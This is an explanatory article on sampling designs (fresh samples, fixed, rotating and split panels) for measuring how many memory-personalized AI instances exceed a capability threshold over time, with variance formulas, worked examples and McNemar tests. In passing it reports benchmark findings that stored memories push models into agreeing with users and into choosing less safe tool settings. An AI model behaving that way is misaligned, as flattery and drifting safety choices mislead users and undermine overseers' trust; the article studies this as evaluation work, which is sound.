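# Rotating panels versus fresh samples for tracking capability across personalized AI instances

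## Personalized instances and the ways to sample them over time

A developer runs a large language model for millions of people from a single set of files. The first chatbots built this way started every conversation from the same blank state, so one test of the model described what everybody was using. One test no longer does, because chatbots and AI agents now save notes about their users and read them before answering, and some business products also retrain part of the model on a customer's data. People now use personalized instances. A personalized instance is the shared base model together with the memory, stored skills, settings or adapter (a small set of extra trained weights) that belong to one user or one tenant. A tenant is an organisation whose members share one customised deployment of the model, such as an accounting firm with its own tax assistant.

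Developers, outside evaluators and regulators all have reason to ask whether the share of instances that can do a particular task is growing, but the question is harder to answer because instances keep changing after release. The task might be harmless, like finishing a month's bookkeeping unaided, or potentially harmful, like finding exploitable flaws in software. Nobody can test millions of instances, so a tester has to draw a sample, wait, and test again. The second test can use the same instances, new ones, or a mixture. Survey statisticians have studied this choice since the 1940s because governments face it when they track unemployment. Much of their theory carries over to AI instances, but unlike a person, an instance can store a test word for word and a developer can copy it whole.

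### What makes one instance differ from another

The simplest kind of personalization is plain text. Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *PersistBench*, write it as a formula. A user $u$ has a memory store $M_u$, a set of short statements such as "the user is vegetarian". When the user sends a query $q$, the system joins the two into one prompt, and the model produces an answer $y$:

$$y \sim f_\theta(\,\cdot \mid M_u \,\|\, q)$$

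The double bar joins the two texts, and $\theta$ stands for the model's weights (the numbers learned in training). The $\sim$ means the answer is a random draw, so the same prompt can give different answers on different tries. The weights are the same for every user, and only $M_u$ differs.

Real memory stores are more complicated than a list of statements. According to OpenAI's help page on ChatGPT memory, remembered information can be in a memory summary, saved memories, past chats, files and connected apps. In 2024, according to OpenAI's *Dreaming*, ChatGPT saved notes only during a conversation and relied on strong cues such as the word "remember". Since 2025 a background process has read through past chats and curated the memory by itself, and in June 2026 OpenAI began rolling out a stronger version, built for hundreds of millions of users. Once July has passed, a note that the user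 is going to Singapore in July becomes a note that the user went, so an instance can change even while its owner isn't using it.

Anthropic's assistant, Claude, now saves memory topic by topic during a conversation, as the company described in August 2026 in *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it*. According to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*, memory is on by default for individual plans, and users can edit single topics, pause memory, or delete it permanently. A reset immediately turns a year-old instance into a new one. Woodward (2026), in *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence*, describes an opt-in beta in which Google's Gemini assistant draws on a user's Gmail, Photos, YouTube and Search, so its memory store includes an inbox that other people write to.

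Unlike individual users, people within a tenant share the changes to their instances. Anthropic's *What Claude Tag remembers* describes a workplace assistant whose memory belongs to a chat channel, not a person. What it saves in a public channel goes into a store that the whole workspace can read. A private channel has its own store and can read the common one but not write to it. One employee's correction in a public channel can therefore reach every colleague, and two channels in the same company are not independent in the way two strangers' chatbots are.

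Microsoft's *Frontier Tuning* (2026) describes a heavier form of tenant customisation, which uses reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on an organisation's own documents and workflows. The customer gets tuned models, skills and surrounding software, all of which keep changing with use. Microsoft's human-resources team reports that successful task completion rose from 13% to 87%. This is a vendor's figure about its own showcase, so it doesn't show what a typical tenant would gain, but it does suggest how much a single instance can change. The product is still in private preview, which Microsoft widened in November 2026.

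Memory and weight updates differ in where the change is stored, and either can apply to a single user or a whole tenant. Microsoft (2026) calls the two routes non-parametric and parametric learning. Non-parametric learning tunes the prompt, skills, tools and choice of model but leaves the weights frozen, while parametric learning changes the weights. Adapters are an efficient form of parametric learning. According to Apple's developer documentation, training an adapter freezes the original weights and adjusts only small added matrices, so many applications can share one base model.

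A tester can read a memory store and delete a line from it, but nobody can reliably do that with weights. Weight updates can also degrade an instance's existing skills, so its score can fall as well as rise. Paula (2026) studies small models that go through repeated rounds of personal adapter training and warns of this effect, called catastrophic forgetting.

The mix of instance types shifts too. OpenAI stopped accepting new fine-tuning jobs in May 2026 from organisations that had never run one, and in July from those that had not used a tuned model in the previous 60 days. Existing tuned models will keep running until OpenAI retires their base models.

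An instance's behaviour can change even when its weights are frozen, because in the formula above the answer depends on $M_u$ as well as on $\theta$. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) makes a correct but narrower point about weights. It argues that if conversations leave the weights unchanged, the system in use is the one the evaluators tested, and their result holds until the developer's next update. It treats looking something up in memory as different from learning it. Learning during deployment would invalidate this reasoning, but as of January 2026 it had not arrived at scale in frontier models.

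### How much the same model varies between users

Wang, Ho and Koyejo (2025), in *The inadequacy of offline large language model evaluations*, tested this with real accounts. They recruited 400 ChatGPT users and 400 Gemini users in the United States through a survey platform. Each participant logged in, pasted in 13 prompts and copied the answers into a questionnaire. For comparison, they sent the same prompts to the same models, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, through the API, where the models have no memory of any user. Nine prompts asked for recommendations. Two were medical questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and two came from ETHICS, a test of basic moral concepts.

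The stateless models repeated themselves more than the personalized ones did. When asked to name companies, stateless models mentioned Tesla in 93% of their answers, while real accounts mentioned it in 35%. Real accounts also varied on factual questions, and between them they gave all four possible answers to one MMLU item.

The size of these gaps warrants caution. Wang and colleagues deliberately picked benchmark questions on which the stateless models already gave inconsistent answers. A chat app also differs from a bare programming interface in more than memory, since it includes the developer's instructions to the model. And two MMLU questions are far too few to score any one user's instance.

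The researchers ran 514 MMLU questions ten times, each time with a different simulated user. In one version, the user was represented by an excerpt of someone's chat history from a public dataset, and in another by a written profile. Scores varied more between simulated users than between repeated stateless runs, and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored lower with every simulated user than in its lowest stateless run. The spread across users was comparable to the 3.7 percentage points that separated the first and fifth models on a public leaderboard. If a threshold fell within that spread, the same model would be above or below it depending on the user.

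Wang and colleagues treat this as a rough lower bound on the effect of real personalization. They may be right, but a random slice of old chat could also distract a model more than a curated memory would. They surveyed each of the 800 real users only once, so their data show that instances differ from each other at one moment but not whether any instance changed over time.

Memory also alters what agents do. *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents* (Dabas, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) introduces MEMDRIFT, a benchmark of 105 invented workplace scenarios. In each one, an agent has to make a tool call, a structured command to other software, and some of its settings matter for safety, performance or legal compliance. The researchers ran every scenario with no stored memories, with neutral memories of the user's private life, and with memories that reveal a trait such as impatience or thrift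 but are irrelevant to the task. For example, an agent that remembers its user likes to skim novels may pick a "quick" check over a "comprehensive" one before it merges a large product catalogue.

The researchers then counted the fraction of critical settings that flipped to a worse value than in the run without memories. Across eight models, this fraction was 0.38 to 0.83 with the biased memories and 0.05 to 0.12 with the neutral ones. The wording of the memories explains only part of this effect. When the team swapped in memories written for other scenarios, the effect was 85% as large for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 41% as large for GPT-5.4.

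A bigger problem for tracking change over time is that even a small proportion of biased memories could produce close to the full effect. This suggests that a handful of new notes could change an instance substantially between two tests, though Dabas and colleagues did not follow any instance over time.

They also refined their scenarios until drift appeared. They call MEMDRIFT a worst-case stress test and leave the rate in ordinary use as an open problem. Pulipaka and colleagues likewise built PersistBench by searching for combinations of memory and query that make models fail. Across 18 models, they report a median failure rate of 53% for irrelevant memories leaking into answers and 97% for memories that push the model into agreeing with the user. Memory can clearly change an instance's behaviour a great deal, but measuring how often it does so among real users would require a sample of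 their instances.

### The exceedance share

"Is the share growing?" needs a number. Call each scheduled occasion of testing a round. Let $U_t$ be the set of all instances active in round $t$, and $N_t$ the number of them. Each instance $i$ has a capability score $S_{i,t}$, its average result on a fixed set of tasks. For a chosen threshold $c$, the exceedance share is

$$P_t = \frac{1}{N_t} \sum_{i \in U_t} \mathbf{1}[S_{i,t} \ge c]$$

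where the bracketed term equals 1 if the instance reaches the threshold and 0 if it doesn't. If 40,000 out of 2 million active instances reach it, the share is 2%.

To use the formula, a tester has to decide what counts as "active", for instance at least one use in the past 30 days, and what counts as "one instance". EY, an accounting and consulting firm, is tuning a Frontier Tuning agent that it plans to give to 75,000 tax professionals. The exceedance share counts that agent once, the same as one person's private chatbot. A tester who cares how many people can reach a capability would have to weight each instance by its number of users.

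Most of the difficulty comes from changes in the population $U_t$ between rounds. Suppose 1,000 instances are active and 100 of them, or 10%, are above the threshold. Over the next six months, 200 users whose instances are below the threshold leave, and nobody joins. The share above the threshold rises to 100 out of 800, or 12.5%, even though no instance has improved.

A developer can also change every instance at once. OpenAI's 2026 memory system scored 82.8% on factual recall in the company's own tests, up from 67.9% for the 2025 system, according to Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization*. $P_t$ describes the instances in use, so a rise in it may have little to do with individual instances learning from their users.

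### Four sampling designs

A fresh sample is a set of instances that the tester draws from the current population each round and has never tested before. A fixed panel is one set of instances that the tester retests every round. In a rotating panel, the tester replaces part of the sample each round, and each instance stays for a set number of rounds. A split panel combines a fixed panel with fresh samples.

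The table shows which instances are tested in each of four successive rounds. Each letter stands for a group of 25 instances, so every design requires 100 tests per round.

| Design | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Overlap with the previous round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh sample | A B C D | E F G H | I J K L | M N O P | 0% |
| Fixed panel | A B C D | A B C D | A B C D | A B C D | 100% |
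| Rotating panel | A B C D | B C D E | C D E F | D E F G | 75% |
| Split panel | A B + C D | A B + E F | A B + G H | A B + I J | 50% |

Overlap between two rounds is the fraction of one round's sample that the tester also tested in the other. In the rotating panel, overlap shrinks as the rounds get further apart. Rounds 1 and 2 share three groups, while rounds 1 and 4 share only group D. Groups A, B and C leave early because all four initial groups start in round 1 and one leaves after each round, so D is the first to serve its full four rounds. With the same 400 tests, fresh samples cover 400 instances, the split panel 250, the rotating panel 175 and the fixed panel 100.

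### Net change and gross change

What a tester can learn from each design depends on which kind of change is at issue. Net change is the difference in the exceedance share between two rounds. Gross change is the movement of individual instances up and down across the threshold, and net change can hide it completely. Take ten instances and a threshold of 70:

| Instance | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
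|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 88 | 81 | 74 | 65 | 62 | 58 | 55 | 51 | 47 | 40 |
| Round 2 | 87 | 83 | 66 | 73 | 61 | 60 | 54 | 52 | 45 | 41 |

Three of the ten instances reach the threshold in each round, so the share is 30% both times and the net change is zero. But two of the ten crossed the threshold between rounds, with instance 3 dropping below it and instance 4 rising above it.

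The two shares alone are not enough to work out how many instances crossed the line. Two 30% readings are consistent with no crossings, but also with six, if all three strong instances fell below the line and three others rose above it. If the capability is dangerous, the number of instances that have had it at some point matters, and in the example that number is four, not three. If the same few instances stay above the line, a developer can look for what their memory stores have in common, which is much harder when the capability keeps appearing and disappearing across the population.

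Fresh samples measure net change in the current population. Because no instance appears twice, they cannot measure gross change, but an earlier test also cannot alter a later score. A fixed panel measures gross change directly for as long as its members remain. But it excludes instances created after the tester drew the panel, so it measures net change in an ageing group of early users that becomes less representative of $P_t$ over time.

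A rotating panel measures both kinds of change, provided that the tester draws each incoming group from the current population. But it can track an instance only while its group stays in the panel. If each group stays for four rounds, the tester cannot check whether an instance that crossed the threshold in round 2 is still above it in round 6. A split panel keeps tracking its permanent half, and its fresh half brings in new instances. However, the tester then has to combine two halves that represent different populations.

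In every design with overlap, raw counts of threshold crossings tend to overstate gross change unless the tester runs each instance several times per round. Scores are noisy because a model's answers are random draws. An instance whose true average is exactly at the threshold will pass about half the time, so it will seem to cross in about half of all pairs of rounds without having changed.

### What developers and evaluators have published

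OpenAI has published the closest thing to a time series, a comparison of its 2024, 2025 and 2026 memory systems on recall, following preferences and keeping up with the passage of time. But it built the tests from constructed examples and describes no sample of users' instances, so the comparison tracks changes in the product rather than in the population of instances. Microsoft's rise from 13% to 87% is a before-and-after figure for one tenant, which Microsoft selected. Dabas et al. and Pulipaka et al. used synthetic memories. Wang et al. used real accounts but tested each only once, and they kept to 13 prompts because participants in their pilot dropped out of longer surveys.

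None of these works reports a capability test repeated on a sample of real users' instances, though a developer could easily run one internally without publishing the results. Wang and colleagues call personalization "consistently neglected" in AI evaluation and ask developers to give researchers anonymized user profiles, or synthetic ones with a similar distribution.

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative notes that regulatory frameworks such as the EU AI Act rest on a distinction between developing a system and deploying it, with most scrutiny coming before deployment. It suggests, among other things, limiting how far a deployed model may drift from its tested state and replacing one-off approval with continuous certification, but says none of its suggestions is fully developed. They also concern models whose weights change in use, whereas a memory store can grow for years without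 changing any weights.

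## How precisely each design measures a change in the exceedance share

An exceedance share estimated from a sample differs from the true share by chance, and a comparison of two rounds contains the chance errors of both. If a tester finds 2% of sampled instances above the threshold in spring and 3% in autumn, the capability may have spread, or the second sample may have included more strong instances by chance. To judge between these explanations, the tester needs the standard error of the estimated change, which is the typical size of its chance error. The standard error depends on how many instances the tester samples and how many of them appear in both rounds.

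### The variance of an estimated change

Write $p_1$ and $p_2$ for the exceedance shares in rounds 1 and 2, and $\hat p_1$ and $\hat p_2$ for the estimates from a simple random sample of $n$ instances in each round. Each instance's result is 1 or 0 and has variance $p(1-p)$, so the average of $n$ independent results has variance $p(1-p)/n$. The variance of the estimated change, which is the square of its standard error, is

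$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat p_2 - \hat p_1) = \mathrm{Var}(\hat p_1) + \mathrm{Var}(\hat p_2) - 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(\hat p_1, \hat p_2)$$

The last term is the covariance, which measures how far the two chance errors move together. With fresh samples, luck in the first draw has no bearing on luck in the second, so the covariance is zero:

$$\mathrm{Var}_{\text{fresh}} = \frac{p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)}{n}$$

When the tester retests some instances, the sampling errors in the two estimates partly cancel. If the first sample happens to contain too many strong instances, the retested part of the second sample probably will too, and subtracting one estimate from the other removes the shared error.

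The size of this effect depends on $p_{11}$, the share of instances above the threshold in both rounds. For one instance, the covariance between its two results is $p_{11} - p_1p_2$. The product $p_1p_2$ is the share that would be above the threshold both times if the two results were unrelated. With overlap $g$, the two samples have $gn$ instances in common. Each of them adds $(p_{11} - p_1p_2)/n^2$ to the covariance of the two estimates, and pairs of different instances add nothing. The total is $g(p_{11} - p_1p_2)/n$, so

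$$\mathrm{Var}_{g} = \frac{p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2) - 2g\,(p_{11} - p_1p_2)}{n}$$

*A framework for sample size calculations in longitudinal surveys* (Elkasabi, Suzer-Gurtekin and Chen, 2023) gives a more general version that allows the two rounds to differ in size.

For a full panel, where $g = 1$, the formula has a simpler form. Let $b$ be the share of instances that cross the threshold upward between the rounds and $c$ the share that cross downward. Then $p_2 = p_{11} + b$ and $p_1 = p_{11} + c$. Multiplying out the numerator and collecting terms gives

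$$p_1 + p_2 - 2p_{11} - (p_2 - p_1)^2 = b + c - (b - c)^2$$

and therefore

$$\mathrm{Var}_{\text{panel}} = \frac{b + c - (b-c)^2}{n}$$

Instances that stay on the same side of the threshold drop out of the formula. Only crossings add to the uncertainty, so a panel is most precise when few instances cross.

These formulas assume that the samples are small relative to the population and that the population is the same in both rounds. They also account only for chance error. If an earlier test changes an instance's later score, adding more instances will not reduce the resulting bias.

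### An example with 2,000 instances

Suppose the tester samples 2,000 instances per round, the true share rises from 2% to 3%, and 1.5% of instances are above the threshold both times. Then another 1.5% cross upward and 0.5% cross downward. The covariance for one instance is $0.015 - 0.02 \times 0.03 = 0.0144$.

| Design | Overlap | Numerator of the variance | Standard error (percentage points) | Chance of detecting the rise |
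|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh samples | 0% | 0.0487 | 0.49 | 53% |
| Split panel | 50% | 0.0343 | 0.41 | 68% |
| Rotating panel | 75% | 0.0271 | 0.37 | 78% |
| Fixed panel | 100% | 0.0199 | 0.32 | 89% |

The last column is the chance of a statistically significant result in a two-sided test at the 5% level. With fresh samples, the one-point rise is only about twice the standard error, so the tester will miss it almost half the time. With a fixed panel, it is more than three times the standard error. Fresh samples would need $0.0487/0.0199 \approx 2.45$ times as many instances to match the panel, or about 4,900 per round. The partial-overlap rows use the simple difference between the two rounds' shares, but a tester can get a more precise estimate by giving the retested instances more weight.

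These numbers depend heavily on $p_{11}$, which no developer has published for deployed instances. If every instance above the threshold in round 1 stayed above it, $p_{11}$ would be 2% and the panel's standard error would fall to 0.22 points. If results in the two rounds were unrelated, $p_{11}$ would be 0.06% and the panel would be no more precise than fresh samples.

Overlap makes the estimate of change more precise, but it doesn't affect the standard error of the round 2 share alone, which is 0.38 points in every row of the table. It makes the average share over both rounds less precise, because the shared errors add up instead of cancelling. The standard error of that average is 0.25 points with fresh samples and 0.31 with a fixed panel. *Rotation Designs and Composite Estimation in Sample Surveys* (Cantwell, 2008) describes rotating designs as a compromise between complete overlap and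 independent samples. The best compromise depends partly on which of these quantities the tester cares about most.

### Choosing a sample size

A tester planning a study can turn the variance formula around and ask how many instances a given change requires. For equal samples, the formula that Elkasabi and colleagues give for proportions amounts to

$$n = \frac{p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2) - 2g\,(p_{11} - p_1p_2)}{\delta^2}\,\left(z_{1-\alpha/2} + z_{1-\beta}\right)^2$$

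$\delta$ is the change the tester wants to detect, $\alpha$ is the accepted rate of false alarms and $1-\beta$ is the desired chance of detection. The $z$ values come from the normal distribution. For a 5% false alarm rate and an 80% chance of detection, the squared term is $(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \approx 7.85$. Detecting the rise from 2% to 3% requires about 3,820 instances per round with fresh samples, 2,690 with half overlap and 1,560 with a fixed panel.

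The required sample is this large mostly because the change is small. In one illustration, Elkasabi and colleagues need only 59 units per round, 22 of them retested, to detect a rise from 50% to 70% with a one-sided test. Because $\delta$ is squared, detecting half the change takes roughly four times the sample. Elkasabi and colleagues also divide the sample size by the expected completion rate, so a tester who expects to lose a fifth of the panel before round 2 would start with 1,950 instances instead of 1,560.

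The paper describes the joint share, $P_{XY}$, as the proportion of units with the same characteristic in both rounds, which a tester could misread. The formula works only if $P_{XY}$ is the share of units that have the capability in both rounds, which is 1.5% in the example. Entering the share whose status stayed the same, 98%, would give a meaningless result.

The other is "gross change". Their method, which they also released as a software package called *nchange*, finds a sample size for net and gross change together. But their gross change is the average change among retested units, in which upward and downward crossings cancel. A tester who wants to know how many instances crossed in either direction needs the standard error of $b + c$, which is

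$$\sqrt{\frac{(b+c)(1-b-c)}{gn}}$$

In the example, 2% of instances cross the threshold, and the standard error of that figure is 0.31 percentage points with a fixed panel and 0.44 with half overlap.

### Why panels gain less when the capability is rare

The benefit of overlap is easier to compare across thresholds if the covariance is put on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one:

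$$r = \frac{p_{11} - p_1p_2}{\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}}$$

When the share is the same in both rounds, the variance of the estimated change is $1 - gr$ times the variance with fresh samples, where $g$ is the fraction of the sample that overlaps and $r$ is the ordinary correlation between the two above-or-below results. Cantwell calculates that with a correlation of 0.8, half overlap removes 40% of the variance and full overlap removes 80%.

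$r$ is usually lower than the correlation between the scores themselves, because turning a score into a yes or no throws information away. It may therefore not be high even when instances' scores barely move between rounds. In simulations reported in *smartcor* (2026), a work on choosing correlation measures, underlying scores correlated at 0.8 gave yes-or-no results correlated at only about 0.59, even when yes and no were equally common.

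The loss grows as the threshold moves into the tail. Suppose scores in the two rounds follow a bivariate normal distribution, meaning that each round's scores form a bell curve and the two are linked by a correlation $\rho$. The same share $p$ is above the threshold in both rounds. Then

$$r = \frac{\Phi_2(z, z; \rho) - p^2}{p(1-p)}, \qquad z = \Phi^{-1}(p)$$

where $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is the point on a standard bell curve with a share $p$ below it, and $\Phi_2$ is the probability that both scores fall below that point. The bell curve is symmetric, so this equals the probability that both scores fall in the top $p$. The formula is standard in credit risk. Palaisti (2026), in *Portfolio-Size Constraints on Default Correlation*, uses it for two borrowers who may both default, and it applies equally to one instance tested twice.

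At a 50% share, $\Phi_2$ equals exactly $\tfrac14 + \arcsin(\rho)/2\pi$. With $\rho = 0.9$ this is 0.428, so $r = (0.428 - 0.25)/0.25 \approx 0.71$. At a 2% share, numerical integration gives a joint share of 1.16%, so $r = (0.0116 - 0.0004)/0.0196 \approx 0.57$. The table extends the calculation to other shares with the same score correlation of 0.9.

| Share above the threshold | Share above both times | Of those above in round 1, still above in round 2 | Correlation $r$ | Fresh instances needed to match a panel of 1,000 |
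|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 42.8% | 86% | 0.71 | 3,480 |
| 10% | 6.9% | 69% | 0.65 | 2,890 |
| 2% | 1.16% | 58% | 0.57 | 2,330 |
| 0.1% | 0.044% | 44% | 0.44 | 1,790 |

This happens because a bell curve thins out quickly. When half the instances are above the threshold, many are far enough above it to stay there after a small drop. But when only 2% are above it, most of those are so close to the threshold that a small drop takes them below it. A panel is still better than fresh samples in every row, but its advantage roughly halves between the top row and the bottom.

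How much of this applies to AI instances depends on the bell-curve assumption, which there is good reason to doubt. *The Underlying Dynamics of Credit Correlations* (Berd, Engle and Voronov, 2010) shows that as the share approaches zero, $r$ approaches the tail dependence coefficient, which measures how reliably extremes occur together. This coefficient is zero for a bivariate normal distribution with $\rho$ below 1. For other distributions, however, the paper points out that ordinary correlation and correlation between extremes can be quite independent of each other.

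Suppose a capability comes from one stored skill, such as a saved script for searching code for flaws. 2% of instances have the script and score far above the threshold, and no others come close. If 90% of them still have it in the next round and new adopters replace the rest, then $p_{11}$ is 1.8% and $r$ is about 0.90. A fixed panel would then be as precise as about ten times as many fresh instances. The normal model puts that ratio at only 2.3 for the same 2% share. So a tester should look at the scores near the threshold before assuming that rarity will greatly reduce a panel's advantage. It probably will if the scores tail off smoothly, but is less likely to if the high scores form a separate cluster.

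A change in the share also limits $r$. *Measuring Dependence between Events* (2024) shows that the highest possible correlation between two yes-or-no results depends on how common each one is. With shares of 2% and 3%, $r$ cannot exceed 0.81 even if no instance drops below the threshold, because some must have crossed it to produce the rise.

For comparison with real survey data, Cantwell gives about 0.8 as a realistic correlation for being employed in the US Current Population Survey and about 0.5 for being unemployed. Unemployment is much rarer than employment, but rarity probably explains only a small part of the difference. Under the normal model, a correlation of 0.86 at a 50% share would still be about 0.81 at a 5% share. Unemployment is also temporary, and people try to leave it. The comparison therefore supports the broader point that $r$ is low for conditions that don't last. Whether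 a rare AI capability lasts is an open question.

### Gaps, noise and updates

Correlation also fades with time. Andersson, Andersson and Lundquist, in *Estimation of change in a rotation panel design*, used data from the Swedish labour survey, which interviews each person once a quarter for two years. Their correlations are for estimated totals from samples with seven-eighths overlap. Dividing by 7/8 gives the correlations for individual people:

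| | One quarter apart | One year apart |
|---|---|---|
| Employed | 0.86 | 0.75 |
| Unemployed | 0.54 | 0.33 |

With the unemployment figures, a full panel would remove 54% of the variance of a quarterly change but only 33% of the variance of a yearly one. A rotating panel's advantage shrinks more over a long gap, because its overlap falls along with the correlation between a person's earlier and later results. That correlation could fall much faster for AI instances than for people, since owners can reset their instances.

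Noisy tests lower the correlation too, because they add false crossings.

A panel measures change less precisely after an update that reorders instances than after one that raises every score by the same amount, which keeps their order intact. For example, a developer might replace the software that retrieves memories, improving instances with short, tidy memory stores and making those with long ones worse. The exceedance share could still rise from 2% to 3%, as before, while $p_{11}$ falls from 1.5% to 0.5%. Upward crossings then rise to 2.5% and downward crossings to 1.5%, and the standard error of a 2,000-instance panel increases from 0.32 to 0.45 points. Fresh samples would give 0.49, so the panel loses most of its advantage.

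Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern among test questions in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, which compared versions of the same language model on 25,282 questions. Rerunning the unmodified Llama-3.1 8B model changed 1.3% of the results from right to wrong or the reverse. A compressed version, which stores the model's numbers less precisely, changed 8.7%, yet its overall accuracy differed by only 0.04 points. This is only an analogy for a panel, with questions in place of instances, but it shows that an update can change many individual results while leaving the total almost the same.

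The tester has to estimate $p_{11}$ from the retested instances, and errors in this estimate can make the panel look more precise than it is. Andersson and colleagues warn that people who answer in both rounds tend to have more stable results than those who drop out, which biases the estimated correlation upward. A small bias matters a great deal when the correlation is high. If the true correlation is 0.90 and the tester estimates 0.93, the variance calculated for a full panel will be 30% too low.

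They also tested a shortcut that Statistics Sweden had used. It combined a correlation calculated from people's raw answers with variances that the agency had reduced by using registers of job seekers and ages. In their simulation, this understated the variance of the quarterly change in employment by 21%, and the 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only 92% of the time. Calculating the correlation from what remained after the register adjustment nearly removed the problem. Developers hold similar records on every instance, such as its age and the size of its memory store, so they could use the same adjustment, but they could also understate the variance if they calculated the correlation from raw scores.

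### Testing for a change when few instances cross

With a rare capability, a panel of thousands may produce only a few dozen crossings. The 2,000-instance example, with counts exactly as expected, looks like this:

| | Below in round 2 | Above in round 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below in round 1 | 1,930 | 30 | 1,960 |
| Above in round 1 | 10 | 30 | 40 |
| Total | 1,940 | 60 | 2,000 |

The McNemar test, which the statistician Quinn McNemar introduced in 1947, uses only the 30 upward and 10 downward crossings. If the true share had not changed, an instance that crossed would be equally likely to have gone either way, like a fair coin. So the question becomes how often 40 tosses would split at least as unevenly as 30 to 10. The quick version of the test divides the difference by the square root of the total:

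$$\frac{30 - 10}{\sqrt{30 + 10}} \approx 3.16$$

On a normal curve, this corresponds to a two-sided p-value of 0.0016, the probability of a result at least this lopsided if nothing had changed. The exact version of the test adds up the coin-toss probabilities directly and gives 0.0022. If the tester had instead found the same shares in two fresh samples of 2,000, with 40 and 60 strong instances, the p-value would be about 0.043, which is far weaker evidence of a change.

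The choice of version hardly matters with 40 crossings, but it does with seven. If six are upward and one is downward, the quick version gives a p-value of 0.059 and the exact version gives 0.125. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, recommend a compromise, the mid-p test, which subtracts the probability of the observed split from the exact two-sided p-value. In this example it gives 0.070.

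Fagerland and colleagues calculated the false alarm rates of these tests in 9,595 scenarios with 10 to 100 pairs and a target of 5%. The quick version exceeded the target in 29% of scenarios, but its rate was never higher than 5.4%. The exact version never exceeded the target but was far too conservative, with an average rate of 2%, so it would miss real changes more often. The mid-p test also stayed below 5% in every scenario and was almost as sensitive as the quick version. Fagerland and colleagues advise against using the exact test in any situation.

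Kübler and colleagues nevertheless chose an exact test for comparing language models. Its conservatism mattered little for them because their comparisons often involved more than a thousand changed answers. For a panel with few crossings, the mid-p test is the better choice. Kübler and colleagues also used a one-sided test, checking only for deterioration. A tester who asks only whether a capability is spreading could likewise test only for an increase, which would halve the p-value, but has to decide this before seeing the data.

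Their results also show how much pairing can matter with real models. One compressed version of Llama-3.1 8B scored 0.79 points lower than the original, with a paired standard error of 0.19 points, so the drop was about four standard errors. If they had treated the two sets of answers as independent, the standard error would have been about 0.44 points, and the drop would have fallen just short of significance in a two-sided test.

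Since only crossings affect the test, Kübler and colleagues suggest removing questions that are unlikely to change. They ran the original model ten times, with some added randomness, on the 12,032 questions in MMLU-Pro, and the result never varied on 5,604 of them. The remaining questions contained 86% and 89% of the changed answers in two comparisons with compressed models.

A tester could likewise retest instances near the threshold more often than those far below it. Retesting a random fraction of the distant instances is safer than dropping them altogether, because an instance that acquires a powerful new skill could jump from far below the threshold to far above it. A tester looking for dangerous capabilities would most want to catch such a jump. Each distant instance retested would need a correspondingly larger weight. The simple McNemar test no longer applies once the weights differ,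 so the tester would have to calculate the variance separately for each group.

### Instances that change together

All the calculations above treat instances as independent, but instances within a tenant often aren't, because workplace channels can share memory. If the 30 upward crossings came from three companies with ten channels each, the tester may have observed only three independent events. The McNemar test would then greatly overstate the evidence for a change.

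Elkasabi and colleagues account for grouping by multiplying the sample size by a design effect, the factor by which grouping increases the variance. With equal groups of $m$ instances, it is roughly $1 + (m-1)\kappa$, where $\kappa$ is the correlation between members of the same group. For a panel, $\kappa$ is the correlation between their changes, not their scores. If a tester draws ten channels from each of 200 companies and their changes are correlated at 0.1, the design effect is 1.9. The standard error of the 2,000-instance panel then rises from 0.32 to 0.43 points, and the tester would need 3,800 channels from 380 companies to bring it back to 0.32.

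Partial overlap complicates this further, because a tester might replace whole companies or only some of their channels. Berger and Priam (2016), in *A simple variance estimator of change for rotating repeated surveys*, developed a regression method for such cases and applied it to European household surveys. The method handles two-stage samples, such as companies and then channels, and runs on standard statistical software. A tester who replaces whole companies also has to count overlap in companies, because a new channel in a company that stays in the sample may share most of its memory with the channel it replaced.

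## Rotation schedules and estimators that combine old and new instances

When a tester replaces part of the sample each round, the rotation schedule sets how many rounds each instance stays and whether it ever returns. The schedule determines how much of the sample any two rounds share, so one that works well for comparing one quarter with the next can be useless for comparing one spring with the following autumn. The tester also has to combine results from the retested and new instances, and a plain average is usually not the most precise way to do it.

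Statisticians first worked on these problems in farm surveys. *Statistical investigation of a sample survey for obtaining farm facts* (Jessen, 1942) reported on two surveys in Iowa. Matched samples measured differences between years 2.5 to more than 20 times as efficiently as independent samples, depending on the item. If every farm was in both samples, these figures imply correlations of roughly 0.6 to 0.95 between a farm's two results. In 1950 H. D. Patterson published the theory for replacing only some of the units.

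### How a schedule fixes the overlap

Statistics Canada's *Guide to the Labour Force Survey* describes a schedule in which a dwelling in one of the provinces stays in the survey for six consecutive months and then leaves for good. The sample has six parts, and the agency replaces one each month, so neighbouring months share five-sixths of their dwellings. Months three apart share half, and months six or more apart share none.

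The US Current Population Survey uses a more elaborate pattern called 4-8-4. It dates from July 1953, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Redesign of the Sample for the Current Population Survey*. Interviewers visit a household for four months, stop for eight, and return for four more. The sample always contains eight groups of households, each at a different stage, so 75% of it overlaps from month to month and 50% from year to year.

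The overlap between two samples a given time apart is the number of pairs of tests that far apart in one group's schedule, divided by the group's total number of tests. A US household that joins in month 1 has interviews in months 1, 2, 3, 4, 13, 14, 15 and 16. Six pairs are one month apart, so the overlap is 6/8. Four pairs are twelve months apart, which gives 4/8. No pair is six months apart, so the January and July samples share no households.

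Monthly testing may be too frequent if each AI instance has to complete a long set of tasks. One quarterly alternative is the schedule Statistics Canada uses in the northern territories, where it interviews each household every three months for two years, eight times in all. Another is a shortened, quarterly version of the US pattern, in which each instance is tested for two rounds, left out for two and tested for two more (2-2-2).

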